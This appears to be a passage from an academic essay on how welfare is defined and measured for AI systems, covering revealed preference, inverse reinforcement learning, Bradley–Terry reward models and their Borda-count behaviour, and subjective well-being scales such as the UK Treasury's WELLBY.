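Economists had their own operationalist movement, and they settled on choice as the operation. Their theory of the consumer began in the 1870s with the idea that people maximize utility, then understood as a quantity of pleasure. As Hands explains in *The Road to Rationalization*, economists later revised the theory twice, each time partly to bring it closer to something they could observe. In the 1930s and 1940s they reduced utility to a ranking, so they needed to know only which of two things a person would rather have, not how much pleasure either would give. But a ranking still can't be observed directly. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from what people buy, an approach that became known as revealed preference theory.

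Cohen (1995), in *Samuelson's operationalist-descriptivist thesis*, traces the influence of operationalism on this work. Samuelson wanted to rid economics of metaphysics and showed how to redefine utility operationally as revealed preference. Timponelli (2021) finds that Samuelson, Piero Sraffa and Wassily Leontief all drew on Bridgman. He thinks their attempts failed, partly because of the limits of operationalism, since they never eliminated concepts that have no measuring procedure.

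### The consistency axiom and the case for choice

In Samuelson's theory, someone who chooses A when B is available reveals a preference for A over B. These preferences form a ranking only if the person's choices are consistent. The weak axiom of revealed preference is the assumption that someone who has chosen A when B was available will choose B only when A is not available.

Suppose that coffee costs £1 a packet and tea £2, and a shopper with £10 buys six packets of coffee and two of tea. She could have bought two of coffee and four of tea for the same money, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket. The next week coffee costs £2 and tea £1, she has £8, and she buys the second basket. This is consistent with the axiom, because the first basket would now cost £14. But if both drinks had cost £1 that week, she could have bought the first basket for £8. Buying the second would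 then have violated the axiom, because her two choices would have revealed a preference for each basket over the other.

The best argument for this approach is that choices can be observed without knowing what people think or feel. Two economists who disagree about what pleasure is can still agree about what is in a shopper's basket. The approach also respects people's own judgement. The shopper knows more about her tastes, health and plans than an economist does, and an outsider who overrules her choices needs a reason to think he knows better. She also has to pay for what she chooses and live with it, which gives her a reason to take care that she wouldn't have when answering a survey. The approach is also practical for a company building an AI system, because it already has records of billions of choices.

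### Beliefs and motives

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. He uses an example from another philosopher, Francesco Guala, in which two men go to the same pizzeria. Vincent goes because he likes it best, while Tony prefers another one that he wrongly thinks is closed. Both men make the same choice, so anyone who infers preferences from choices alone will be wrong about Tony. YouTube had the same problem when it relied on clicks, which depend on what viewers expect a video to be.

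*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) replies that economists can account for beliefs when they describe the options. On this view, Tony did not choose between two pizzerias, because he believed only one was open. Preference can then still be defined by behaviour. Hausman answers that the options are then no longer observable, since someone watching Tony walk in can't tell which options he thought he had. This seems right, and it removes much of the theory's original attraction. Economists would need to find out what people believe, and they couldn't infer this from behaviour alone without already knowing something about what people want.

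People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter prefers one candidate to another, but no single voter chooses who wins. Economists can say that she would choose the first candidate if the decision were hers. But Hausman argues that this prediction rests on facts about her present state of mind, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, raised a different problem: people choose for reasons other than their own good. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken, hears that it would have been the small one, and says he therefore has nothing to complain about. But the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, not because he would enjoy it more. Sen uses "commitment"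 to mean acting on a principle even though it makes one worse off, and distinguishes it from sympathy, in which another person's happiness makes one happier too. He also points out that economists use "preferred" to mean both "chosen" and "better for the person". A system designed to raise welfare has to identify what is better for people, and a record of their choices does not establish that.

Philosophers still disagree about whether revealed preference theory is good science. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real states of mind that scientists infer, much as physicists infer electrons. Critics complain that if "preferred" only means "chose", then saying that people chose what they preferred explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a theory can explain by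 bringing many different choices under one pattern, without identifying their causes. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that the recent defences fail. This dispute matters less for welfare than it may seem, because a theory can predict choices such as buying coffee very well without showing that they are good for the people who make them.

### Welfare economics for inconsistent choosers

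Real people violate the consistency axiom, and behavioural economists have tried to work out what they can still infer about welfare from those people's choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose a stricter test than Samuelson's. Roughly, x is better for someone than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They write this as xP\*y and call it unambiguous choice. Under weak assumptions, the relation has no cycles (x above y, y above z, z above x), so an analyst can use it to compare outcomes. They show that no other criterion ranks more options without sometimes overruling what people choose.

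Someone asked at noon to choose between going to bed at midnight and watching videos until two might choose bed, then choose the videos when midnight comes. These choices violate Samuelson's axiom, and Bernheim and Rangel's test does not rank the two options. That caution may be good enough for an economist assessing a tax, because many of the other comparisons will be clear. But a recommender system has to show something at midnight, and a measure that doesn't rank the options gives it no guidance. To get a ranking, the designer would have to treat one of the choices as a mistake, and the choices themselves don't show which one it is.

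In a later paper, Bernheim explains that this framework defines welfare directly in terms of choice instead of well-being or people's underlying objectives. He prefers this because he thinks attempts to infer or measure well-being run into serious conceptual difficulties. The definition has the same drawback as Bridgman's approach. A consistent choice can never turn out to be a mistake, so even the addict in Parfit's example would be choosing well by definition.

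### Inferring a reward from behaviour

AI researchers adopted the idea that behaviour reveals what people want. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes how they extended it from shopping to how an AI system should act, an approach that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize as "preferentist". One of the most direct versions is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to behave in ways that earn a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The first algorithms, from the early 2000s, looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour earned more reward than the alternatives by the widest margin.

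A system could instead copy the behaviour, but a reward function is more useful. For example, someone who slows down near schools even when late presumably cares about not hitting children. A system that has learned this can apply it on roads the driver has never seen. It can also drive better than the driver, whereas a system that only copies will repeat the driver's mistakes.

To make the inference, the system has to assume something about how well people pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without such an assumption. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into a way of behaving. The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and errors. The system sees only the behaviour π = p(R),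 and many pairs produce the same π. The simplest example takes two lines:

- A perfect planner with reward R picks the action with the highest R.
- A perfectly perverse planner with reward −R picks the action with the lowest −R, which is the action with the highest R.

Someone who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and always picks the best option, drinks tea. So does someone who values tea at −1 and coffee at 0, and always picks the worst. More generally, a planner p maps a reward function R to behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so (−p)(−R) = p(R). The two people therefore act identically in every situation, and observing their choices can't distinguish them, but a system built to please them should give the first tea and the second coffee. Samuelson's axiom doesn't rule out the second person, because someone who always picks the worst option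 chooses consistently.

Researchers already knew that behaviour never fully determines a reward function. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what a perfect planner does. That ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of options stays the same, and researchers can resolve some other ambiguities by observing a perfect planner in more varied environments. When the planner is unknown, the ambiguity is no longer harmless, and observing more environments doesn't resolve it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Drawing on earlier work, they add that whatever the system then does, its shortfall from the best result under some reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

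Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that preferring simpler pairs doesn't help. Putting a minus sign in front of both p and R makes the program only slightly longer. Worse, some of the shortest programs describe people unlike any real person. In one, the person wants nothing and simply behaves in a certain way. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, and the person picks the highest reward every time. This second description is revealed preference taken literally, since it implies that everyone always wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.

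A believable account of a person would be much longer. In an experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. An account of these buyers would have to give the size of this bias for each good and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument does depend on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true account of a person is a single symbol, but they would have to know that account already to design the language.

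### What breaks the tie

Researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational: they make random errors but choose better options more often. The chance of choosing action a is then proportional to e^(βR(a)), where R(a) is the action's value to the person and β sets how reliably the person chooses well. Suppose someone takes tea over coffee 73% of the time. Tea is worth 1 more than coffee if β is 1, and 1 less if β is −1. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so the researcher assumes that β is positive to get a usable answer.

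Hardly anyone would object to this assumption, since people who reliably did the opposite of what they wanted would not live long. The perverse planner proves that some assumption is necessary, but it is not a realistic worry. Cases are harder when people make systematic errors and informed observers disagree about which choices are the errors. The person watching videos at midnight may value them more than sleep, or may value sleep more but give too much weight to whatever is immediately available. Under a noisily rational model, each late night raises the inferred probability that the person values the videos more than sleep.

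Researchers can build particular biases, such as impatience, into a model of how a person chooses, and estimate them together with the person's preferences. Some researchers who study recommender systems model each user as having an impulsive system and a reflective one. These models can do better than simple revealed preference, but someone has to decide beforehand that impatience is a bias and not part of what the person wants. Researchers can also ask people whether they regret a choice. This adds useful evidence, but researchers have to assume that people's reports are closer to the truth than their choices, because answering a question is also behaviour, and someone whose decision-making was perverse enough would report regretting the choices they were glad they made.

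Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions, which a designer could try to identify and give to the system. But people agree least in the cases where the system most needs these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about which of their own choices had been rational.

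### The voting rule inside a reward model

Chat assistants depend on a similar assumption, because developers usually fit reward models with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. As Lambert presents it, each answer has a hidden strength, and a judge prefers answer i to answer j with a probability equal to i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score r, this becomes

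P(i preferred to j) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. These probabilities come from the noisily rational formula for two options with β set to 1.

The formula gives each answer one score, whoever is judging. If 55% of labellers prefer one answer and 45% prefer another, the model treats their disagreement as noise in measuring a single quantity. But the labellers may be certain of their choices and want different things, in which case the reward model has to combine their preferences into one ranking, as an election does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on how developers sample, label and fit the data.

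Suppose that 55% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C in pairwise votes by 55 to 45. Now suppose that developers collect the same very large number of comparisons for each pair and fit a Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the share of people who prefer each answer to each of the others, the sum of those shares for each answer, and the best-fitting scores when A's score is set to 0.

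| Answer | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Sum | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

The model puts B first. It even predicts that 63% of people will prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

The example reflects a general result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a model fitted in this way ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average share of the vote against every other candidate. The table here adds the shares up instead, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) does, which gives the same order.

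Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in any one score no longer improves the model. For answer B, this means that

σ(r_B − r_A) + σ(r_B − r_C) = P(B beats A) + P(B beats C).

The left side is what the model predicts, 0.63 + 0.82, and the right side is what people chose, 0.45 + 1.00. Both come to 1.45. The model gets each comparison wrong but the total right. An answer's predicted total rises with its score, so the answer with the largest total has the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every answer any score. Neither holds for a real reward model, so it follows the Borda count only approximately.

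B may still be the better choice, because it is everyone's first or second preference, while A is the last choice of 45%. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over those with strong support and strong opposition, and that critics think this rewards blandness. Which answer is better for people depends on how much they care, which rankings don't record. If the majority value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and the minority value B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0, then B is worth 9.45 on average and A only 5.5. But if the majority value B at only 1, and the minority value B at 10, C at 9.5 and A at 9, then A is worth 9.55 and B 5.05. Each person's ranking is the same in both cases, so the comparisons and the fitted model are identical.

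Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which a company trains an assistant to help high-school students with college admissions and asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Most customers are well off and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Most users gain slightly, while the students who needed the grant lose a great deal. If developers instead collected numerical ratings and fitted a model to the average, the size of each gain and loss could count, but only if people used the scale in the same way.

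The winner can also change when nobody's preferences do. Language models often produce several slightly reworded versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count is sensitive to such near-duplicates. In the example above, if the pool contained nine versions of A instead of one, and people were evenly split between those versions, each would total 5.10 and B would total 5.05, so A would come first. Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the model, treating the minority as noise. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first again.

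Labellers who understand the rule also have a reason to lie. If the 55% who want A report the ranking A, C, B, the totals become 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, so A wins. These papers contain little evidence that ordinary labellers do this, but an organized group with a stake in an assistant's answers might.

Training then magnifies whatever the reward model has learned. If the system maximizes the reward r minus a drift penalty with weight λ, as described earlier, ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to give A or B before training. With λ at 1, B's lead of 0.53 makes it 1.7 times as likely as A. With λ at 0.1, B becomes about 200 times as likely, and A, the answer most people preferred, almost disappears. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which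 trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This method has the same problem because it still represents everyone's choices with a single set of scores.

One person's choices raise the same difficulty. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the data, including who is choosing, what day it is, and which mistakes the person tends to make. If someone ranks three evening activities one way on 55% of evenings and another way on the rest, a model fitted to all the choices combines the two rankings by Borda count. This settles a conflict that Bernheim and Rangel's test would leave open, but nobody has given a reason to think the result is in the person's interest. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can at least see where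 a single score hides a conflict.

### How researchers use preferences in practice

These problems would matter less if researchers treated preferences as fallible evidence of something they had defined separately. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined whether researchers do this. They started from four papers on training AI systems with human preferences, each with more than 1,000 citations, and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They ranked these by citation count and dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of the co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

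Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated them as measurable. Most (82%) used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% based values on principles. Some form of utility maximization appeared in 87%, and 91% did not specify whose values they covered. Just over half treated values as fixed, which excludes the possibility that a system changes them.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. Smart and colleagues say that pairs of readers agreed about 85% of the time overall, but the figures they list for individual questions average about 70%. Readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22 for this question. It was 0.47 for whether a paper relies on preferences or principles. The choice of starting papers also affects the percentages,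 because researchers who cite work on learning from preferences are more likely than others to use preferences themselves. The review is therefore better evidence about this branch of alignment research than about the whole field. Within that branch, the gap between 82% and 9% is too wide for disagreements between readers to explain.

In their paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the method aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the company's labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Smart and colleagues quote this passage from the paper, which is one of the four they started from.

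## Defining well-being by what people report

Asking people how they are doing avoids some of the problems with inferring well-being from their choices. Researchers can ask about things nobody chooses, such as bereavement or a noisy neighbour, and people can report that a choice left them worse off. But nobody knows how much well-being a rating of 7 out of 10 represents, whereas the items a shopper buys can be counted. Most disputes about self-reports concern how analysts may use such ratings.

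### What researchers ask

The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, distinguishes life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life), affect (feelings at a particular time) and eudaimonia (roughly, the sense that one is living well and that what one does is worthwhile). The table lists the main instruments.

| Instrument | What people answer | Scale | Theory it suits best |
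|---|---|---|---|
| Life-satisfaction question | "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) | Desire theory, applied to life as a whole |
| Cantril ladder | Which step they stand on, if the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst | 0 to 10 | Desire theory, applied to life as a whole |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Whether they agree with five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | 1 to 7 for each, giving a total of 5 to 35 | Desire theory, applied to life as a whole |
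| PERMA-Profiler | 23 questions, such as how often they become absorbed in what they are doing | 0 to 10 for each | Objective list theory |
| Experience sampling | How they feel when a phone prompts them | Varies, for example 0 to 100 | Hedonism |
| Day reconstruction | How they felt during each episode of the previous day | 0 to 6 for each feeling | Hedonism |

The life-satisfaction question, the ladder and the Satisfaction with Life Scale let respondents decide what matters in life and how much. One statement in the Satisfaction with Life Scale, "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life," is close to desire theorists' definition of welfare.

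The PERMA-Profiler is a questionnaire named after the five elements of well-being in psychologist Martin Seligman's theory: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. It resembles an objective list, but because people rate themselves, it records how accomplished or well supported they feel. Its overall score is an average that weights the five elements equally, which is convenient but needs justification.

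Experience sampling comes closest to what Bentham's theory requires, because an analyst can add up feelings over time. But the prompts interrupt people, so in 2004 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced day reconstruction, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt during each one. In their study of 909 employed women in Texas, watching television scored higher than looking after children. A system that maximized those ratings might therefore suggest more television. Many of the mothers presumably found time with their children more worthwhile, which ratings of feelings don't capture.

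Self-report instruments cannot detect whether a person's life is what they think it is, so someone in Nozick's experience machine could sincerely report being completely satisfied.

The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends three questions for official surveys, covering life satisfaction, whether the things one does are worthwhile, and average pain over the past seven days. If a survey has room for only one, it recommends life satisfaction. The OECD also offers questions about yesterday's feelings, but considers them unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people, because yesterday may have been unusual for any one person. A system that tailors its choices to one user can't average over thousands of people, so it would have to ask that user many times.

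General questions may also miss what matters in a particular place. *Designing Positive AI* (Van der Maden, 2024) describes a project at Delft University of Technology with 20,311 participants during the pandemic. In an experiment with 1,719 of them, a questionnaire developed with students and staff compared favourably with a globally validated one and with one designed for the domain. Local questions can help a university decide what to fix, but it can't directly compare its scores with those from places that ask different questions.

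### A price for a point of life satisfaction

The UK government has gone further than most in using these answers to make decisions. Its unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Frijters and Krekel (2022) describe a government that maximizes expected life satisfaction measured this way. Ignoring details, it would maximize

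W = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ (Lᵢₜ − L₀) / (1 + ρ)ᵗ ],

where Lᵢₜ is person i's life satisfaction in year t, L₀ is the level at which life is no better than not living, and ρ is a discount rate, which the Treasury initially sets at 1.5%.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a randomized trial finds that a programme raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000, or £2,600, per person per year, which officials can compare with the programme's cost. They can also compare programmes by cost per WELLBY, without using the £13,000 value. In one of the Treasury's illustrations, a programme for patients costs £2,000 per person and raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points over a year, while another costs £550 and raises it by 0.55. The first costs about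 £3,200 per WELLBY and the second £1,000.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the price is a compromise between two methods. The lower figure stays as close as possible to the value the government already placed on a year in good health. The upper figure comes from academic estimates of what people would pay for a change in life satisfaction.

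The lower figure depends on which score counts as zero welfare. According to Frijters and Krekel, very healthy people normally score about 8, and people are indifferent between living and not living at about 2, though the Treasury uses 1 as the zero point. At £10,000 per WELLBY, a healthy year is therefore worth £70,000 (seven WELLBYs) if the zero point is 1 and £60,000 (six WELLBYs) if it is 2. The choice matters most for the worst-off people, since a year of life at 1.5 counts as a benefit with a zero point of 1 and as a harm with a zero point of 2.

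Reported well-being can also yield quite different values from other methods. The Treasury discusses a study for Anglian Water, a water company, that linked survey answers to flood records. Using WELLBYs, the study valued sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property, compared with £101,500 when researchers asked customers what they would pay to avoid the risk. For sewage flooding outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. The Treasury suggests that the gap may arise because the WELLBY values were based on floods people had experienced, while the customers were asked about hypothetical ones.

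The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for assessing public spending, tells officials that no single summary figure is enough to judge value for money, so they don't simply choose the option with the most WELLBYs. They also have to consider who gains and loses, what the estimates leave out, and how uncertain they are. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the government would update the 2021 guidance on well-being, the Chancellor did not announce one, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

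The Treasury also warns that life satisfaction is unlikely to register small changes such as extra trips to the cinema. Most of a recommender system's decisions have smaller effects than that. A large platform could partly compensate by surveying many users. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, an experimenter needs roughly 630,000 answers in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 points. That might be feasible for comparing two versions of a ranking formula, but not for working out whether one video was good for one viewer.

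### Unequal steps

Adding up WELLBYs treats every step on the scale as equally valuable, so going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8. The Treasury lists this among its assumptions. If the assumption is wrong, even a simple comparison of averages can give the reverse of the correct ranking.

Suppose a survey scores "not too happy" as 0, "pretty happy" as 1 and "very happy" as 2. Everyone in group X answers "pretty happy", while in group Y 40% answer "not too happy" and 60% answer "very happy". Y has the higher average, 1.2 to 1. But the numbers are only labels for the answers. If "pretty happy" is really three-quarters of the way from "not too happy" to "very happy", it should be scored as 1.5, and X then has the higher average, 1.5 to 1.2, though nobody has changed their answer.

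Relabelling can reverse the result because Y has more people at both the bottom and the top of the scale. If Y had a smaller share of people at 0 and a larger share at 2, it would rank higher whatever number the middle answer was given. In general, relabelling cannot reverse a ranking if one group has at least as large a share of people above every cut-off on the scale as the other.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that researchers can't use these scales to rank two groups' average happiness without assuming how happiness is distributed in each group. Each answer covers a range of happiness, so two groups could give identical answers and still differ within each range. Researchers often assume a bell curve, but that isn't enough unless the two groups have exactly the same spread.

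To see why, let h be happiness on a scale where each group's values follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose group A has μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and group B has μ = 0.4 and σ = 1.2. A is happier on average. Now suppose happiness is really eʰ, so that each step up in h is worth more than the one before. The average of eʰ is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is 2.72 for A and 3.06 for B. Everyone remains in the same order and would give the same survey answer, but B is now happier on average.

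Bond and Lang's earlier working paper found that well-known conclusions depended on this choice. These included conclusions about whether an American experiment that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods made them happier. They also included the Easterlin paradox, the claim that economic growth doesn't make countries happier even though richer people within them are happier than poorer ones. In the published version, Bond and Lang tested nine areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions needed to rank groups without assuming a particular shape.

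### How people use the scale

Bond and Lang proved that reversals are possible, but a reversal may require people to use the scale in a way that nobody does. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald looked for evidence in what people do after answering. They found that the less satisfied people are with their job, relationship, home or health, the more likely they are to change jobs, divorce, move or go to hospital. The pattern is close to a straight line in data from Britain, Germany and Australia.

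This is good evidence that the answers contain real information, but it supports equal steps between answers only if the chance of leaving also rises linearly with true dissatisfaction. Kaiser and Oswald give reasons to think it does, but nobody can check this without another measure of dissatisfaction. Wedgwood had the same problem when he assumed that clay shrinks in proportion to its temperature.

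Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tried to measure directly how far people depart from equal steps. They summarize the departure by C, the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if one gap spans the whole scale. In the example of groups X and Y, moving the middle label from 1 to 1.5 gives a C of 0.5. The groups' ranking reverses once the label passes 1.2, where C is 0.2.

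They surveyed 1,268 people in the UK and estimated C in four ways:

- They asked half the respondents to treat the life-satisfaction scale as having equal steps, and compared their answers with those of the other half, which gave a C of 0.105.
- They had people rate their height from "extremely short" to "extremely tall", then asked for it in feet and inches (0.111).
- They did the same with weight (0.151).
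- They had people move sliders on a screen to show how they interpreted the gaps (0.105). In this test, 42% indicated equal steps.

All four methods give steps that are only mildly unequal, but they differ on which steps are larger, so researchers can't use them to correct the scale. The height and weight tests also assume that people rate their lives the way they rate their bodies.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 72 economics papers containing 28,513 estimates of how some factor relates to well-being. If any relabelling is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that a factor that seemed to go with higher well-being goes with lower well-being. If C has to stay below 0.15, the share falls to 18%. Virtually none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level can change sign under such mild relabelling. In papers from the top five journals, measures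 of trust and attitudes to risk, which economists use with less controversy, were more vulnerable than measures of well-being.

Reports are fairly reliable about whether something is good or bad for people on average, but much less reliable about how good or bad it is compared with something else. In studies comparing different people at one time, unemployment lowers life satisfaction about 2.37 times as much as a one-unit fall in the logarithm of household income. Taken literally, this means losing a job is as bad as losing 91% of household income. Mild relabelling of the response scale moves the ratio between 1.32 and 3.29, or between 73% and 96% of income. In studies that control for fixed differences between people, the ratio ranges from about 3.2 to 9.1.

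A system that maximizes a total needs these trade-offs as well as the signs. Suppose a change to a platform moves 100 people from 3 to 4 and 90 people from 8 to 7. If all steps on the scale are equal, the total rises by 10 points. If the step between 7 and 8 is a fifth larger than the step between 3 and 4, the total falls by 8 points. The available evidence cannot rule out a difference of that size.

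### Comparing one person with another

Kaiser and Lepinteur assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way. A separate worry, described in *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, is whether two people who both rate their happiness 5 out of 10 are equally happy. Economists largely stopped comparing people's feelings after Lionel Robbins attacked the practice in 1932, and returned to the subject only in the 1970s.

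Two people with the same welfare can give different answers for two reasons. Suppose person i's answer is aᵢ + bᵢw, where w is the person's true welfare. A high aᵢ means the person gives high answers in general, perhaps out of politeness. A high bᵢ means the person uses more of the scale for the same range of experience. If researchers ask the same person before and after a change, aᵢ cancels out, but the difference between the two answers still depends on bᵢ, since it equals bᵢ times the change in welfare. Someone with a high bᵢ might go from 4 to 8, while a more reserved person with the same improvement goes from 5 to 7.

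This does little harm in a comparison of two towns with a similar mix of people. But a system that allocates benefits to individuals would learn to favour those whose answers change most, because the same improvement adds twice as much to the total when it goes to the less reserved person. Dividing each person's answers by their spread would remove the difference, but it would also give the small ups and downs of a placid life the same weight as swings between misery and joy.

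Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and co-authors have tried to measure differences in how people use rating scales by asking calibration questions, in which everyone rates the same thing. If one person consistently gives higher ratings than another, they presumably use the scale differently. In a sample of about 3,350 Americans recruited online, the researchers found substantial differences that correlated with demographic characteristics. Correcting for them changed some conclusions about well-being but not others. The method assumes that people use the scale the same way for calibration questions as for questions about their lives.

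Comparisons between people may still be useful, because people who answer a survey usually want others to understand them and so have a reason to use the scale as they think others do. Refusing to compare people doesn't avoid the problem either, since giving each labeller's vote the same weight in a reward model is itself a comparison between them. What Works Wellbeing (2020), a British research centre, openly states the assumption that when analysts add up life satisfaction, every individual counts equally and so does every point on the scale.

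### Weather, politics and question order

In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people interviewed by telephone on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives than people interviewed on rainy days. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first mentioned the weather, apparently because people then discounted its effect on their mood. In a 1988 study, Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, with a correlation of −0.12, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Many readers concluded that people make up an answer from whatever is on their minds.

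Larger studies have produced results more favorable to the surveys. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared weather records with the answers of more than a million Americans and found no reliable effect of the day's weather on life satisfaction. Later experiments on mood, with more participants than the early ones, found small effects or none. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi combined studies of question order and found that its effects were usually small too. People therefore seem to base their answers mostly on things that stay the same from day to day, such as health and relationships.

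Some context effects are real, however. Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives much lower when the survey company Gallup asked them about politics first. The effect was nearly as large as that of becoming unemployed, but it shrank after Gallup added a question in between. The OECD now tells statistics offices to put well-being questions near the start of a survey, and not straight after questions about income, politics or discrimination. People also give higher ratings by telephone than in person, and consistently lower ones online.

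A constant distortion does not bias comparisons if researchers ask everyone in the same way. It becomes a problem when the organization that wants a higher score also decides when to ask. A company could raise its average score, without making anyone better off, by asking users just after they finish something enjoyable.

### Getting used to things

People adapt to many changes, so a report soon after an event may give a poor idea of its lasting effect. A 1978 study asked 22 lottery winners, 22 of their neighbours and 29 people paralysed in accidents to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the neighbours 3.82 and the paralysed group 2.96. The paralysed group was clearly less happy than the neighbours, so the study does not prove that nothing makes a lasting difference, though people often cite it for that. It shows this at most for the lottery winners, and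 samples this small could not have detected a modest benefit from winning.

The Treasury's review of studies that follow people over time also finds mixed evidence. Marriage raises satisfaction only briefly, though people in stable partnerships remain more satisfied than people who aren't in one. Unemployed people stay less satisfied for as long as they are out of work. People don't seem to get used to noise or disagreeable working conditions, and they continue to benefit from volunteering.

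Even when scores recover, their meaning can be unclear. Suppose someone rates her life 7, develops a chronic illness, drops to 4, and is back at 7 two years later. She may feel as good as she did before, which is the only case a hedonist would count as a full recovery. She may have given up some ambitions and satisfied new ones, which a desire theorist might count as a recovery, depending on whether the abandoned ambitions still matter. Or she may feel worse but rate her life 7 because she now compares herself with other patients. This last case is a change in how she uses the scale, and nobody should count it as a recovery. Experience sampling could help distinguish it from the first case, but the same shift can affect ratings of momentary feelings.

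When people are asked therefore matters a lot if their reported well-being is the target. A company that asks users how they feel one day after each product change will favour changes whose benefits soon fade over those whose benefits take months to appear.

### Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

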